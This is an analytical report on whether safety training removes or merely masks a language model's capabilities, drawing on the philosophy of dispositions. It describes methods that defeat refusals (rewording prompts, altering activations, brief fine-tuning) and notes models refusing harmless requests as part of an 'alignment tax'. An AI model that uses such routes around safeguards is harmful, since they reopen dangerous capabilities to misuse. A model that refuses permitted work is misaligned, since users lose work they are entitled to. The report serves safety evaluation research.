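# Does Safety Training Remove a Language Model's Capabilities or Mask Them?

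## Refusal training and the question it raises

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers first train the model to predict text, using an enormous amount of writing, and then train it much more briefly to act as an assistant. Refusals come from this later stage, and they often fail. A model that declines a request may comply after someone rewords the request, alters the model's internal signals while it runs, or trains it a little further. Why this happens is unsettled. Refusal training may leave the model's capability (what it can do, as distinct from what it does when asked) intact and only hide it, or it may damage the capability, which the later intervention then rebuilds.

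### What pretraining leaves in the weights

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by a very large number of connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights determine how the model turns input into output. Pretraining sets the weights. The developer has the network predict each next word in a text from the words before it, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this process uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody writes facts or rules into the network by hand, so anything the resulting "base model" can do without outside help comes from the weights that pretraining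 produced.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the base model as an approximation of a probability distribution: it learns how likely each stretch of text is, given its training corpus. This objective does not favour considerate answers over reckless ones. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) gives examples from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model continued "The ACLU fights for" in the first person plural, as though it were the American Civil Liberties Union, and "Medicare for All would" in the style of a hostile campaign speech. The base model has no single voice because its corpus has none, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that it will also reproduce harmful and biased patterns. If the corpus contained instructions for something dangerous, the base model may be able to repeat or extend them.

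### How fine-tuning and human feedback teach refusal

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines post-training as all training that follows large-scale pretraining on mainly web data. Most post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than its pretraining used.

In supervised fine-tuning, people write prompts together with ideal answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. To teach refusal, the developer mixes in harmful prompts and pairs them with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises, written out here for a single example:

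$$\text{loss} = -\log p(y_1 \mid x) - \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \log p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Here x stands for a prompt, and y_1 to y_n for the successive words or word-pieces of the demonstrated answer. The model assigns a probability p to each piece given the prompt and the pieces before it, and the loss is small when those probabilities are high. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the examples, which pair ordinary instructions with answers and harmful prompts with refusals. The share of refusals can be small. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues that when refusals made up about 5 percent of the examples, the model often responded safely to about 95 percent of toxic prompts, typically with no loss of general capability.

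One reason refusal training needs so little data may be that a stock refusal is easy to learn. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared training on a fixed refusal, on a fixed sentence that was fluent but irrelevant to the prompt, and on safe answers written for each prompt. Learning the fixed refusal resembled learning the irrelevant sentence. This suggests that a model can learn the refusal as one canned output for a broad class of prompts, largely regardless of each prompt's content. The comparison doesn't address what happens to the answer that the refusal replaces.

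Imitation is limited because qualities such as harmlessness or tone are hard to write down as one correct response, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes, and people find it easier to compare answers than to write a perfect one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses such comparisons. Annotators rank several answers to the same prompt, for instance by how harmful they are, and the developer combines rankings that differ, perhaps by majority. The developer then trains a separate network, the reward model, on thousands of these rankings to predict how people would judge an answer. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. If annotators prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, refusals become more probable. A common algorithm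 for this last step limits each update so that training does not destroy the model's existing language abilities, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the weights directly from the comparisons.

Tam ran the same openings through the version of Llama that had been through this process. The ACLU prompt now produced a third-person list of the organisation's causes, and the Medicare prompt produced a neutral description of a policy proposal. Both versions gave much the same advice on how to cook a steak.

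Both kinds of training score only the model's outputs. The loss above has a term for each token of the desired answer but none for what the weights encode about the subject of a harmful prompt, and the reward model scores only the text. Training can therefore reach the same low loss either by leaving the old knowledge intact and routing harmful prompts to a refusal, or by damaging that knowledge while teaching the model to refuse.

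### Refusals and wrong answers in a test score

Suppose the manual for a fictional kettle, the Brindle, gives its tank size, boiling time and descaling procedure. One model, the ignorant model, had no copy of the manual in its pretraining text. Another, the refusing model, did, but its developer later trained it to decline every question about the Brindle. A tester asks each model twenty questions about the kettle and gives a point for each correct answer. Both score zero, because the ignorant model gives wrong answers, such as an invented tank size, and the refusing model replies that it cannot discuss the Brindle.

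A model that refuses to answer test questions can score lower than one that doesn't know the answers, because of how tests are usually marked. Kalai and colleagues note that many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a blank or an "I don't know", so declining to answer never scores higher than guessing. On a twenty-question test with four options per question, an ignorant model will get about five right by luck, while a model that could have passed easily but refuses to answer will get none.

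Reading the replies instead of the score separates the two models, since one makes mistakes and the other refuses. It would not separate the refusing model from a damaged model that also had the manual in its pretraining text and learned to decline, but whose refusal training disturbed the weights that stored the manual. The damaged model would get the tank size wrong if it answered, but because it declines, its transcript matches the refusing model's word for word.

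The scoring problem arose in practice in 2026, when evaluators tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports two scores by the testing firm Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When an older Anthropic model answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, the combined score was 93.18 percent, which ranked second. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the score was 55.56 percent, which ranked 94th. The higher score includes the older model's answers, so it does not measure Fable 5 alone.

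These refusals came from outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* attributes them to classifiers, smaller automated systems that detect a forbidden request and send it elsewhere. This is easy to verify for the successor, Fable 5.1, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1, a second release with identical weights and looser safeguards for vetted users. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 22.90 percent on the SRE Bench benchmark, which drops to 10.69 percent when the firm counts as failures the 195 of 262 tasks that involved a substitute model. The weights were the same for both scores, so the drop is not evidence that they had lost any capability.

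Refusal training changes a model's weights, so testers can't easily check whether it removed a capability or masked it. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models, without safeguards, that testers can run, but that version has had different training. If it succeeds at a task, that shows what the refusing model could have done before it learned to refuse, but not what it can still do.

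### Two hypotheses about the return of refused behaviour

On the masking hypothesis, refusal training blocks a capability that stays in the weights. The whole Brindle manual is still there, but the model has acquired a habit that interferes with using it. Philosophers would say the training masks a disposition, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. If so, elicitation, meaning any attempt to get a model to show a capability, only has to overcome the habit, and the return of the behaviour is an unmasking.

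On the removal hypothesis, refusal training damages or deletes the capability, and elicitation reconstitutes it, wholly or in part. The model might rebuild it from examples supplied by the person eliciting the behaviour, from fragments that survived the training, or from its general competence. For example, a model that knows a lot about kettles could work out a plausible descaling procedure without the manual. "Restoration" is a useful neutral word for the capability's return because it leaves open whether the capability was rebuilt or unmasked.

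Refusal training uses little data, the algorithm often limits the size of its updates, and general abilities usually survive. This evidence fits an added habit of refusing better than wholesale removal of capabilities. But many abilities share the same weights, so training could damage a capability that the developer's examples never exercise, and the survival of general abilities does not show that this particular one survived. Both hypotheses could also be partly true. A model might lose half of what it knew about a subject, or keep the facts and lose the skill of applying them.

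Three findings set off the question:

- Users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, although developers have made this harder, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
- Changes to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a particular prompt, can also switch refusal off: Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in those numbers mediates refusal, an account that *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes as too simple.
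- Brief fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the examples look benign, an observation from 2024 that *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) cites in looking for ways to supplement training on refusal examples.

The findings differ in how strongly they show that a capability survived refusal training. A new prompt or a change to the activations leaves the weights as they were, so a correct answer that follows must come from the weights refusal training produced, plus any hints in the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a skill that appears afterwards might be new. A model can also stop refusing and still fail at the task. If the Brindle model stops refusing but states the wrong tank size, it is complying again, but the capability may be gone.

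### Why the difference matters for control

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in the opinion paper *Position* that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment, which they define as making a model follow human intentions and values. Whether a response is aligned depends on context, since information that suits a classroom may be illegal to act on elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control is meant to set hard limits that hold in every context by inhibiting or erasing particular capacities so that they "cannot be elicited in either benign or adversarial use cases". For example, Siddiqui and colleagues argue that a model should never provide detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, regardless of who asks or why.

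Siddiqui and colleagues argue that refusal training does not meet that definition. They classify methods by whether they suppress a capability or remove it, and they place refusal training and RLHF under suppression, writing that RLHF suppresses unwanted behaviour "at best". Their reason is that strong elicitation brings the behaviour back. But both hypotheses predict this, so the classification assumes that elicitation unmasked the capability, which may well be right. They come close to this difficulty when they list, among the open problems, the lack of any evaluation that can certify that a capability is absent rather than merely not observed. They add that unlearning, which is training meant to delete particular knowledge or skills, has the same problem, since supposedly deleted knowledge has re-emerged in several studies.

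They also mention the "alignment tax", the loss of performance on ordinary tasks that often accompanies post-training, and conjecture that most of it comes from the effort to control capabilities. If post-training does weaken abilities that nobody meant to change, that lends some support to the removal hypothesis. But one of the symptoms they cite is the refusal of harmless requests, which blocks a capability rather than removing it. Some of the measured tax could be refusals marked as wrong answers, as in the Brindle problem.

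The practical stakes are highest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. Because a user with the weights can bypass outside classifiers, Siddiqui and colleagues regard control over the training data as the most robust defence for these models. A model that never read the dangerous material has no hidden capability to recover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on filtered text, that still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or word-pieces) of material related to biological threats. Building a capability from nothing can evidently take a great deal of data, so when a capability returns after a few examples, it is hard to conclude that the model learned it from nothing. But filters miss some of the dangerous text, and a model may derive harmful conclusions from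 harmless facts or find them through a search tool.

Siddiqui and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would need no separate control. They reply that attackers exploit alignment's sensitivity to context. The second is that knowledge in a large model is too diffuse for anyone to remove a dangerous part without harming general reasoning. They largely grant the difficulty but argue that making elicitation harder is still worthwhile, because most adversaries have limited resources. If success is measured by the resources elicitation takes, a deleted capability that an amateur can rebuild in an afternoon is worse protected than an intact one behind an obstacle that few people have the resources to overcome. An evaluator who has to report what a model can do also needs to know whether elicitation unlocked a capability the model already had or created a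 new one.

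## Finks, masks and mimics: why a disposition may not show

A wine glass is fragile even if nothing ever hits it, and most people would still call it fragile inside packing so thick that no blow could break it. Fragility is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. The condition that triggers the response, here a blow, is called the stimulus, and the response, here breaking, is called the manifestation. Philosophers trying to define dispositions have run into odd cases in which what an object would do differs from what it is disposed to do. These cases also help clarify what a language model's success or failure on a test means.

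### The simple conditional analysis

The obvious definition uses a conditional with "would":

> x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C were the case.

On the "simple conditional analysis", an object x is disposed to produce a manifestation M in response to a stimulus C if and only if x would produce M if C occurred. A glass, for example, is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if it were struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Dispositions* (2006) lists Ryle, Goodman and Quine among the philosophers who endorsed this analysis.

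The word "would" matters because it lets us describe objects that are never tested. Carnap had earlier tried a plain "if": if x goes into water, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves. That rule doesn't settle whether a sugar lump is soluble if nobody has put it in water, whereas "it would dissolve" can be true of the lump even then. Vetter sets out the standard reading of such conditionals in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*: "x would M if C" is true when x does M in all the possible situations with C that are closest to the actual one.

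On the simple analysis, the refusing model in the Brindle example is not disposed to state the kettle's tank size, because it would not state it if asked. The analysis therefore does not distinguish this model from the ignorant one. A benchmark that marks refusals as wrong answers does not distinguish them either, because it applies the same rule.

### Martin's electro-fink

C. B. Martin published a counterexample to the simple analysis in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire connected to a machine, the electro-fink, which detects when a conductor touches the wire and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. While nothing is touching the wire, it is dead, but it would conduct if a conductor touched it. The conditional is therefore true even though the wire lacks the disposition.

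The machine can also run in reverse. The wire is then live, but the machine makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is disposed to conduct, yet no current would flow if a conductor touched it. So the disposition can be present while the conditional is false, and the "if and only if" fails in both directions.

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, explains why such cases are possible. Ordinary causes can create or remove dispositions. For example, glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. The stimulus itself can be such a cause. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if the stimulus would remove it before it could show, and the lack of a disposition finkish if the stimulus would supply the disposition in time for it to show.

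Someone might object to the timing. If the disposition takes a moment to vanish, then for that moment the object has both the disposition and the stimulus, so it should respond. If the disposition vanishes instantly, the story requires a kind of causation that doesn't normally occur, and intuitions about it may not be reliable. Lewis answers that a disposition sometimes needs time to produce its response, so it can vanish partway through. For example, a current has to flow strongly enough for long enough to electrocute someone, and a fast circuit-breaker, which is a real-life reverse-cycle electro-fink, can cut it off before then.

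Another objection is that the protected object has a more complicated disposition, made up of fragility and a tendency to lose it. Lewis replies with a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. The sorcerer has done nothing to it, but he has resolved to cast a spell that will make it sturdy the moment anything hits it. Until then, the glass is an exact copy of the unprotected, fragile glasses from the same production line. Lewis argues that it is therefore fragile too, because dispositions are intrinsic, meaning they belong to a thing in itself, whatever its surroundings. The protection comes from the sorcerer's disposition. Lewis makes the same point with Willie, a weakling and a pacifist. It is unwise to bother Willie because of his very big brother's disposition to hurt anyone who does.

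### Masks and mimics

A packed glass is a different case, because the glass itself does not change when something hits it. The packing absorbs the shock, so the glass stays whole but, on the usual view, is as fragile as before. Johnston raised such cases in 1992 and described the disposition as masked. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, calls the interfering thing an antidote, after the example of a person who swallows a poison and lives because they have taken an antidote, though the poison itself has not changed.

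On Bird's account, a manifestation normally needs a causal basis and suitable background conditions as well as a stimulus. The causal basis is the underlying property of the object that produces the manifestation, such as the microstructure of the glass. The background conditions are usually in the object's surroundings. A fink removes the causal basis, whereas an antidote or mask disrupts the background conditions. A fink therefore has to act after the stimulus and before the manifestation would have occurred, but a mask can be in place long before the stimulus, as packing usually is.

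A mask need not be perfect. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, considers bubble wrap that lowers a glass's chance of breaking in a fall from 100 percent to 10 percent. If the glass breaks anyway, Turyn thinks the wrap still counts as a mask, since otherwise nobody could know whether it was one until after the fall. A mask can also weaken a manifestation without preventing it, as a lid on a cup of tea keeps in most of the heat. A disposition can also fail to show when nothing interferes with it. For example, a fair coin that lands heads is still disposed to land tails half the time.

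A mimic is the reverse of a mask. It produces the manifestation of a disposition in an object that lacks that disposition. Lewis's example, which he owes more or less to Daniel Nolan, is the Hater of Styrofoam. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when something strikes it, and when the Hater hears that sound, he comes over and tears the dish apart. So if the Hater is within earshot, the dish would end up broken if something struck it, but hardly anyone would call it fragile.

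### Lewis's repair, and why masks defeat it

Lewis wanted to keep a conditional definition, so he looked for one that holds fixed whatever a fink would take away. With some simplification, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also makes, it runs:

> x is disposed to M when C if and only if x has an intrinsic property B such that, if C held and x kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause x to M.

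B is the causal basis. The sorcerer's glass now counts as fragile, because it has a microstructure that would combine with a blow to cause breaking if the glass were struck and the microstructure stayed the same. The spell would in fact change the microstructure, but the definition concerns the more far-fetched situation in which it doesn't. The wire on the reverse cycle counts as live for the same reason. The wire on the ordinary cycle counts as dead, because it doesn't yet have the property that would make it conduct.

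Lewis added the condition that a disposition's causal basis must include every property the object itself needs to produce the effect. Suppose a glass has property B but lacks B′, and a blow breaks a glass only if it has both. Suppose also that a blow would instantly supply B′. The glass would then break, partly because of B, yet it seems wrong to call the glass on the shelf fragile. Lewis also describes a glass that loses the causal basis of its fragility when a blow arrives and at once gains a different one. It breaks, but the breaking does not manifest the fragility it had on the shelf.

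Masks are still a problem for this definition. When something hits the packed glass, the glass keeps its microstructure for as long as the definition requires and still doesn't break, so the definition implies that it isn't fragile. Holding the causal basis fixed helps only against interference that removes the causal basis, and packing doesn't remove it. Mimics cause the opposite problem. The styrofoam dish keeps the structure responsible for its sound, and that structure and the blow together cause the breaking, so the definition implies that the dish is disposed to break.

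Lewis thought that these cases called for describing particular dispositions more carefully, not for changing the general definition. A poison, strictly speaking, is a substance disposed to kill someone who takes it without its antidote. Saying instead that antidotes mask the poison's disposition may be only a different style of what Lewis called "book-keeping". The dish doesn't break by the direct and standard process by which fragile things break. Lewis thought that whether the process matters depends on the dispositional concept. HIV, in his slightly simplified account, kills by disabling the body's defences so that other infections do the damage, yet everyone calls it a lethal virus.

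Lewis's reply about masks is hard to reconcile with his argument about finks. There he relied on the principle that exact copies have the same dispositions, and the packed glass has unpacked copies that are disposed to break when hit. If he now says that the packed glass is disposed to break only when hit without packing, he gives up the principle that made the sorcerer's glass a counterexample. Busck Gundersen (2017) considered several strategies for defending Lewis's definition against masks and mimics and concluded that some fail and the others threaten to make Lewis's amendments redundant. New proposals have continued to appear. For example, Friend's *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions* replaces the single conditional with a system of equations.

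### Counting cases instead of testing one

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, reject matching each disposition with a single conditional. They hold that x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is a fully specific way for the stimulus to occur. For a fall, it would fix the height, the hardness of the floor, the angle and whatever else affects whether the object breaks. The suitable proportion depends partly on context.

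One of their reasons for counting cases is a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. It survives almost any fall, but shatters if it lands on one particular corner at just the right angle and with the right force. Describing the stimulus in more detail does not stop the block from counting as fragile, because the description might happen to specify the very fall that shatters it. A delicate crystal glass can have the opposite peculiarity, a single angle at which it survives. People seem to call the glass fragile and the block sturdy because the glass breaks in almost all falls and the block in almost none. Proportions also allow for degrees of fragility, since one object can break in more cases than another, whereas a single conditional is either true or false.

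The account deals with masks easily. A glass packed in a box still breaks in a suitable proportion of cases, because most ways of hitting it don't involve packing. Likewise, a steel bar does not become fragile just because someone is waiting to smash it. The account's weak point is that it relies on counting cases. There are infinitely many of them, and there is no agreed way to compare the sizes of such collections or to decide how much weight an unusual case should get.

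Chance adds a further difficulty. Vetter describes an object that has a 99 percent chance of breaking in every one of its falls. We can't say outright of any fall that the object would break, so Manley and Wasserman's account seems to imply that it isn't fragile. Vetter instead counts complete possible histories, in each of which the object either breaks or doesn't, and it breaks in about 99 percent of them. Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* uses a similar case against the simple analysis. A glass with a 90 percent chance of breaking when hit is fragile, but it is false that it would break if something hit it, because it might not. Language models raise the same problem because they usually pick each word partly at random, so one prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next.

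### The case that the packed glass is not disposed to break

Some philosophers, including Gundersen (2002) and Choi (2006), think the simple analysis never needed repair. They deny that the packed glass is still disposed to break when hit. They think it is instead disposed to break when hit without the packing. Both claims agree with the simple analysis, since the glass would not break if hit while packed but would break if hit unpacked. They treat the reverse-cycle wire the same way.

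Choi uses Lewis's own method against him. Lewis handled antidotes by including their absence in the stimulus, and the Hater of Styrofoam by including a standard process in the manifestation. Choi points out that one can include the absence of finks in the stimulus too. The simple analysis then handles every counterexample the same way, without mentioning causal bases. Gundersen instead appeals to standard conditions, arguing that a claim about what would happen requires the usual causal link to hold only in normal, or sufficiently nearby, environments.

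*On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that both strategies are either vague or circular, because nobody can list every possible interferer, and the shortcut "if nothing stops it from breaking" presupposes the idea of fragility that the analysis was supposed to explain. Bird objects with the case of a man who has taken dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic, and is then bitten by a cobra. He dies because the venom is poisonous. If being poisonous meant being disposed to kill when no antidote to any poison is present, it could not explain his death, because an antidote to arsenic was present.

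Most of the disagreement is about whether dispositions are intrinsic. Choi accepted in *Improving Bird's Antidotes* (2003) that antidote cases refute the conditional analysis if dispositions are intrinsic. Hájek rejects that assumption. He says that a match in a kitchen is disposed to light but an exact copy of it in a vacuum is not. He also distinguishes being fragile from being disposed to break when struck, which others treat as the same. The sorcerer's glass is fragile in the ordinary sense of the word, but it isn't disposed to break when struck, because the sorcerer will prevent it from breaking.

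An evaluator can accept either side's vocabulary, because both sides agree about what the glass would do inside the box and out of it. In Choi's terms, the Brindle model isn't disposed to state the tank size when asked, but may be disposed to state it when asked in a way that doesn't set off the refusal. The masking and removal hypotheses differ on whether the model has that second disposition, and no choice of definition will settle the question.

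### The schema filled in for a refusing model

These philosophers wrote about glasses, wires and poisons. The table extends their categories to language models, but the table and the two consequences after it do not come from their work. This report takes the causal basis to lie in the weights, since these are what training changes.

| Case | Stimulus | Manifestation | Causal basis | Interferer |
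|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed glass | A blow | Breaking | Microstructure of the glass | The packing, a mask |
| Output filter | A question about the Brindle | The right answer | Weights that encode the manual | A separate classifier, which masks from outside the weights |
| Trained refusal | A question about the Brindle | The right answer | Weights that encode the manual, if they survived the training | A learned habit of refusing, which is a mask only if the causal basis survived |
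| Answer supplied in the prompt | A question with the manual pasted in | The right answer | None for the manual, only the ability to read and copy | The pasted text, a mimic |
| Fine-tuning used as a test | Training on examples, then a question | The right answer | Whatever the weights encode after the training | The training, which removes a mask if the manual was already there and acts as a fink if it puts the manual there |

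The output filter is the easiest case to classify. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and different safeguards, so they are as close to Lewis's exact copies as two models can be. If capabilities are intrinsic, both sets of weights can do the same things. Turyn distinguishes a glass from the glass together with its wrapping. The packed glass is fragile, but the package as a whole isn't disposed to break. Similarly, a developer who reports that its product can't give certain instructions may be right about the product, filter included, and wrong about the model inside it, which is what someone who steals the weights would get.

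Trained refusal is a harder case because any mask would be in the same weights as the knowledge it hides. Philosophers disagree about whether an object can contain its own mask. Even if it can, trained refusal is a mask only if the model still has the knowledge, and a refusal alone is not evidence either way.

A model can repeat an answer pasted into its prompt just by reading it. Whether that should count as having the capability depends on the purpose of the test, much as it did with Lewis's lethal virus. If the test is meant to find what refusal training left in the weights, it matters how the model got the answer, and a copied answer is a mimic. But someone worried about harm may not care whether a model remembered a dangerous procedure or put it together from documents it found with a search tool.

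The proportion account also implies a limit on how far elicitation should go. For a model, the C-cases are the different ways of asking. The Brindle model answers none of the blunt requests, but the proportion may rise if the tester also counts reworded questions, role-play and long conversations. If the tester counts every possible prompt, some will contain the answer, and then even the ignorant model succeeds in some cases. Manley and Wasserman raised a similar objection to definitions that appeal to ideal conditions. Under conditions ideal for breaking, a dropped sheet of paper would break, but paper is not fragile. So a tester has to decide beforehand which prompts count as asking the question and which give the answer away.

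### Why refusal in a frozen model is no fink

A fink removes a disposition's causal basis after the stimulus arrives. In ordinary use, a language model's weights don't change while it reads a prompt and writes its reply. If some of those weights encode the manual, a question about the kettle can't delete them. The refusal therefore isn't finkish. Either the causal basis is present and something is blocking it, or it was missing before anyone asked.

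A tester can put a thousand prompts to a frozen model without altering the capability being tested. If the first 999 fail and the last succeeds, the model had the capability during the failures too, unless the last prompt gave away the answer or the model made a lucky guess.

The argument depends on putting the capability's causal basis in the weights. They are a better choice than the activations if the question is what training removed, because a new conversation starts from the same weights, and whatever the last request did to the activations is gone. Activations do change with each request, though, and a harmful request might put the network into a state in which it can't produce the manual. Someone who located the capability in the activations could therefore see refusal as finkish, as in a borderline case Bird describes. An irascible man who thinks anger is a sin might take a fast-acting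 drug whenever someone provokes him, which changes his neurophysiology and makes his irascibility finkish. If he bit his tongue instead, Bird would regard that as an antidote.

The answer also changes if the object is a whole service. When a classifier detects a forbidden request and sends it to a weaker model, the request itself disconnects the stronger one, much as in Martin's reverse cycle or a circuit-breaker. The service has a finkish capability, while the stronger model's unchanged weights have a masked one. If a model kept learning while people used it, a request could in principle alter its weights before the reply was complete, which would make a real fink possible.

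### How fine-tuning can act like the electro-fink

Suppose a tester suspects that the Brindle model has a capability it doesn't show. She fine-tunes it on some questions and answers about the kettle, then gives it the twenty-question test, and it scores nineteen. She does the same to the ignorant model, and if her examples cover enough of the manual, it also scores nineteen. Before she began, it was true of both models that they would pass if she fine-tuned them and asked, but only one had the capability. The ignorant model is like the dead wire, because the fine-tuning that was meant to reveal the capability created it.

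The comparison is inexact because touching the wire is the stimulus for being live, whereas fine-tuning is not the stimulus for answering a question. Fine-tuning a model before testing it is more like changing a glass before hitting it. Fine-tuning becomes a fink only when the tester treats "train, then ask" as a single probe and takes the result to show what the model was like before the probe. Testers do this when they fine-tune a model to find out what it can already do.

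Lewis's cases show that a success after fine-tuning could mean several things, which a test score can't distinguish. The training may have removed only the habit of refusing, like unpacking a glass, in which case it unmasked a capability. It may have put the whole manual into the weights, which would make the earlier lack of the capability finkish. Or refusal training may have damaged half of what the model knew, and the examples supplied that half. In that case, by Lewis's requirement of a complete cause, the model lacked the capability before fine-tuning, even though the knowledge it had kept contributed much to the success. The examples may also have built a new route to the same answers, with the old knowledge left unused in the weights or overwritten.

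If a model still fails after fine-tuning, the result is ambiguous as well. Training adjusts weights that may serve many purposes, so badly chosen examples could damage the knowledge the tester was looking for. That would be the reverse cycle, in which testing for a disposition removes it.

Hájek would disagree with part of this. In his view the dead wire attached to the electro-fink is disposed to conduct when a conductor touches it, because not every wire would respond to the machine, and this one's readiness to change is already a fact about it. By the same reasoning, a model that a few examples can make competent is already disposed to become competent after a few examples. That is true, and it may be the fact that matters most for a model whose weights anyone can download, since an attacker who gets the answer won't care where it came from. But being ready to learn is different from having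 learned. The ignorant model is also ready to learn, if it learns fast enough, and nobody would infer from this that its pretraining text included the manual.

Under Lewis's definition, a tester would need to show that some property the weights had before fine-tuning would have been all the model needed to produce the answers. She can't check this by holding the weights fixed, because fine-tuning works by changing them. She can consider how much the examples could have taught, and she can run the same procedure on a model that she knows never had the manual. If that model needs a thousand examples to pass and the refusing model needs ten, then the ten examples probably did not teach the refusing model what was in the manual.

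## Whether a model can mask its own capability

The packing that masks a glass's fragility is a separate, removable object, whereas trained refusal is in the same weights as whatever the model learned in pretraining. Some philosophers think that nothing can mask its own dispositions. If they are right, a model that refuses because of its own weights lacks the capability, however much of the relevant knowledge those weights still encode.

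### Intrinsic and extrinsic dispositions

An object's intrinsic properties are the ones it would share with any exact copy, wherever the copy was. A coin's mass is intrinsic, while being in someone's pocket is extrinsic, because an identical coin could be on the pavement. The intrinsic dispositions thesis is the claim that all dispositions are intrinsic. Lewis accepted it but added that the copies must be subject to the same laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that under different laws, a copy of a fragile glass might bend when struck and then regain its shape.

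In 1980 Shoemaker described a problem case for the thesis that dispositions are intrinsic. The key to his front door is disposed to open that door, but if a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses this disposition without itself changing. Defenders of the thesis can reply that the key only ever had the disposition to open locks of a certain type, which it still has. McKitrick argued in 2003 that this reply fails, and she gave other examples of extrinsic dispositions, including weight, vulnerability and visibility. She defined weight as the disposition to make a properly built scale show a given reading in the object's gravitational field, so an object's weight can change when it moves to a different field, even if the object itself doesn't change. Park disputes both her definition and her examples, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the thesis as false.

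Someone can agree with McKitrick that weight and vulnerability are extrinsic and still think that fragility is intrinsic to the glass. Capabilities can also be of either kind. A model with a search tool may be able to quote the Brindle manual and lose that ability when someone disconnects the tool, as the key lost its disposition. What the model can do unaided depends on its weights, so it is much more plausibly intrinsic. Even then, one has to hold fixed the software that runs the weights, as Lewis held fixed the laws of nature.

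### The tricky triangle and the enchanted glass

Choi denied that dispositions can have intrinsic finks while trying to distinguish dispositions from other properties, such as shape. One suggestion is that only dispositions imply a conditional about what would happen. Mellor had objected that triangularity implies one too, since if someone correctly counted a triangle's corners, the result would be three. Choi replied with a tricky triangle, which has all the intrinsic properties of an ordinary triangle, plus one that turns it into a rectangle as soon as anyone starts counting. The count comes to four, although the object was triangular beforehand. So an object can be triangular while the conditional is false, even if nothing outside it interferes.

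Choi then considered a parallel case, a glass with the microstructure of a fragile glass and an intrinsic property that would make it lose that microstructure if anything struck it. He concluded that this glass is not fragile. If he is right about both cases, a built-in fink is compatible with having a shape but not with having a disposition.

Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, reaches the same verdict by changing Lewis's story about the sorcerer. Handfield's sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, so that it turns rubbery by itself when struck, instead of standing by to cast a spell. Handfield thinks the enchanted glass has an odd kind of non-fragility.

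Choi suggests that two tests guide our judgements here. The first is whether the object would respond if the stimulus occurred, and the second is whether some exact copy of it, under the same laws, clearly has the disposition. The packed glass fails the first test but passes the second, because an unpacked copy clearly has the disposition to break. The enchanted glass fails both, because every exact copy carries the enchantment.

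Handfield points out that the copy test works only for intrinsic dispositions, so he adds a case about vulnerability. A soldier without armour is vulnerable, but he stops being vulnerable if a sorcerer enchants him so that he will grow scales before any blow lands. Handfield argues that when we call something disposed to break, we are judging its overall intrinsic state. Adding an intrinsic fink changes that state, so the object may lack the disposition. Triangularity, by contrast, depends only on geometry, and a material that changes shape when someone starts counting its corners keeps the same geometry until then.

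Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, extend the argument to masks. Joon is lactose intolerant because his body doesn't produce lactase, the enzyme that breaks lactose down. He sometimes mixes lactase into a milky drink as an antidote and feels fine, but he is still lactose intolerant. Jim's body produces lactase, and nobody would say that he is lactose intolerant with a permanent antidote. Handfield and Bird conclude that when an antidote is part of what a person is, it removes the disposition altogether.

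### The replies, and Choi's reductio

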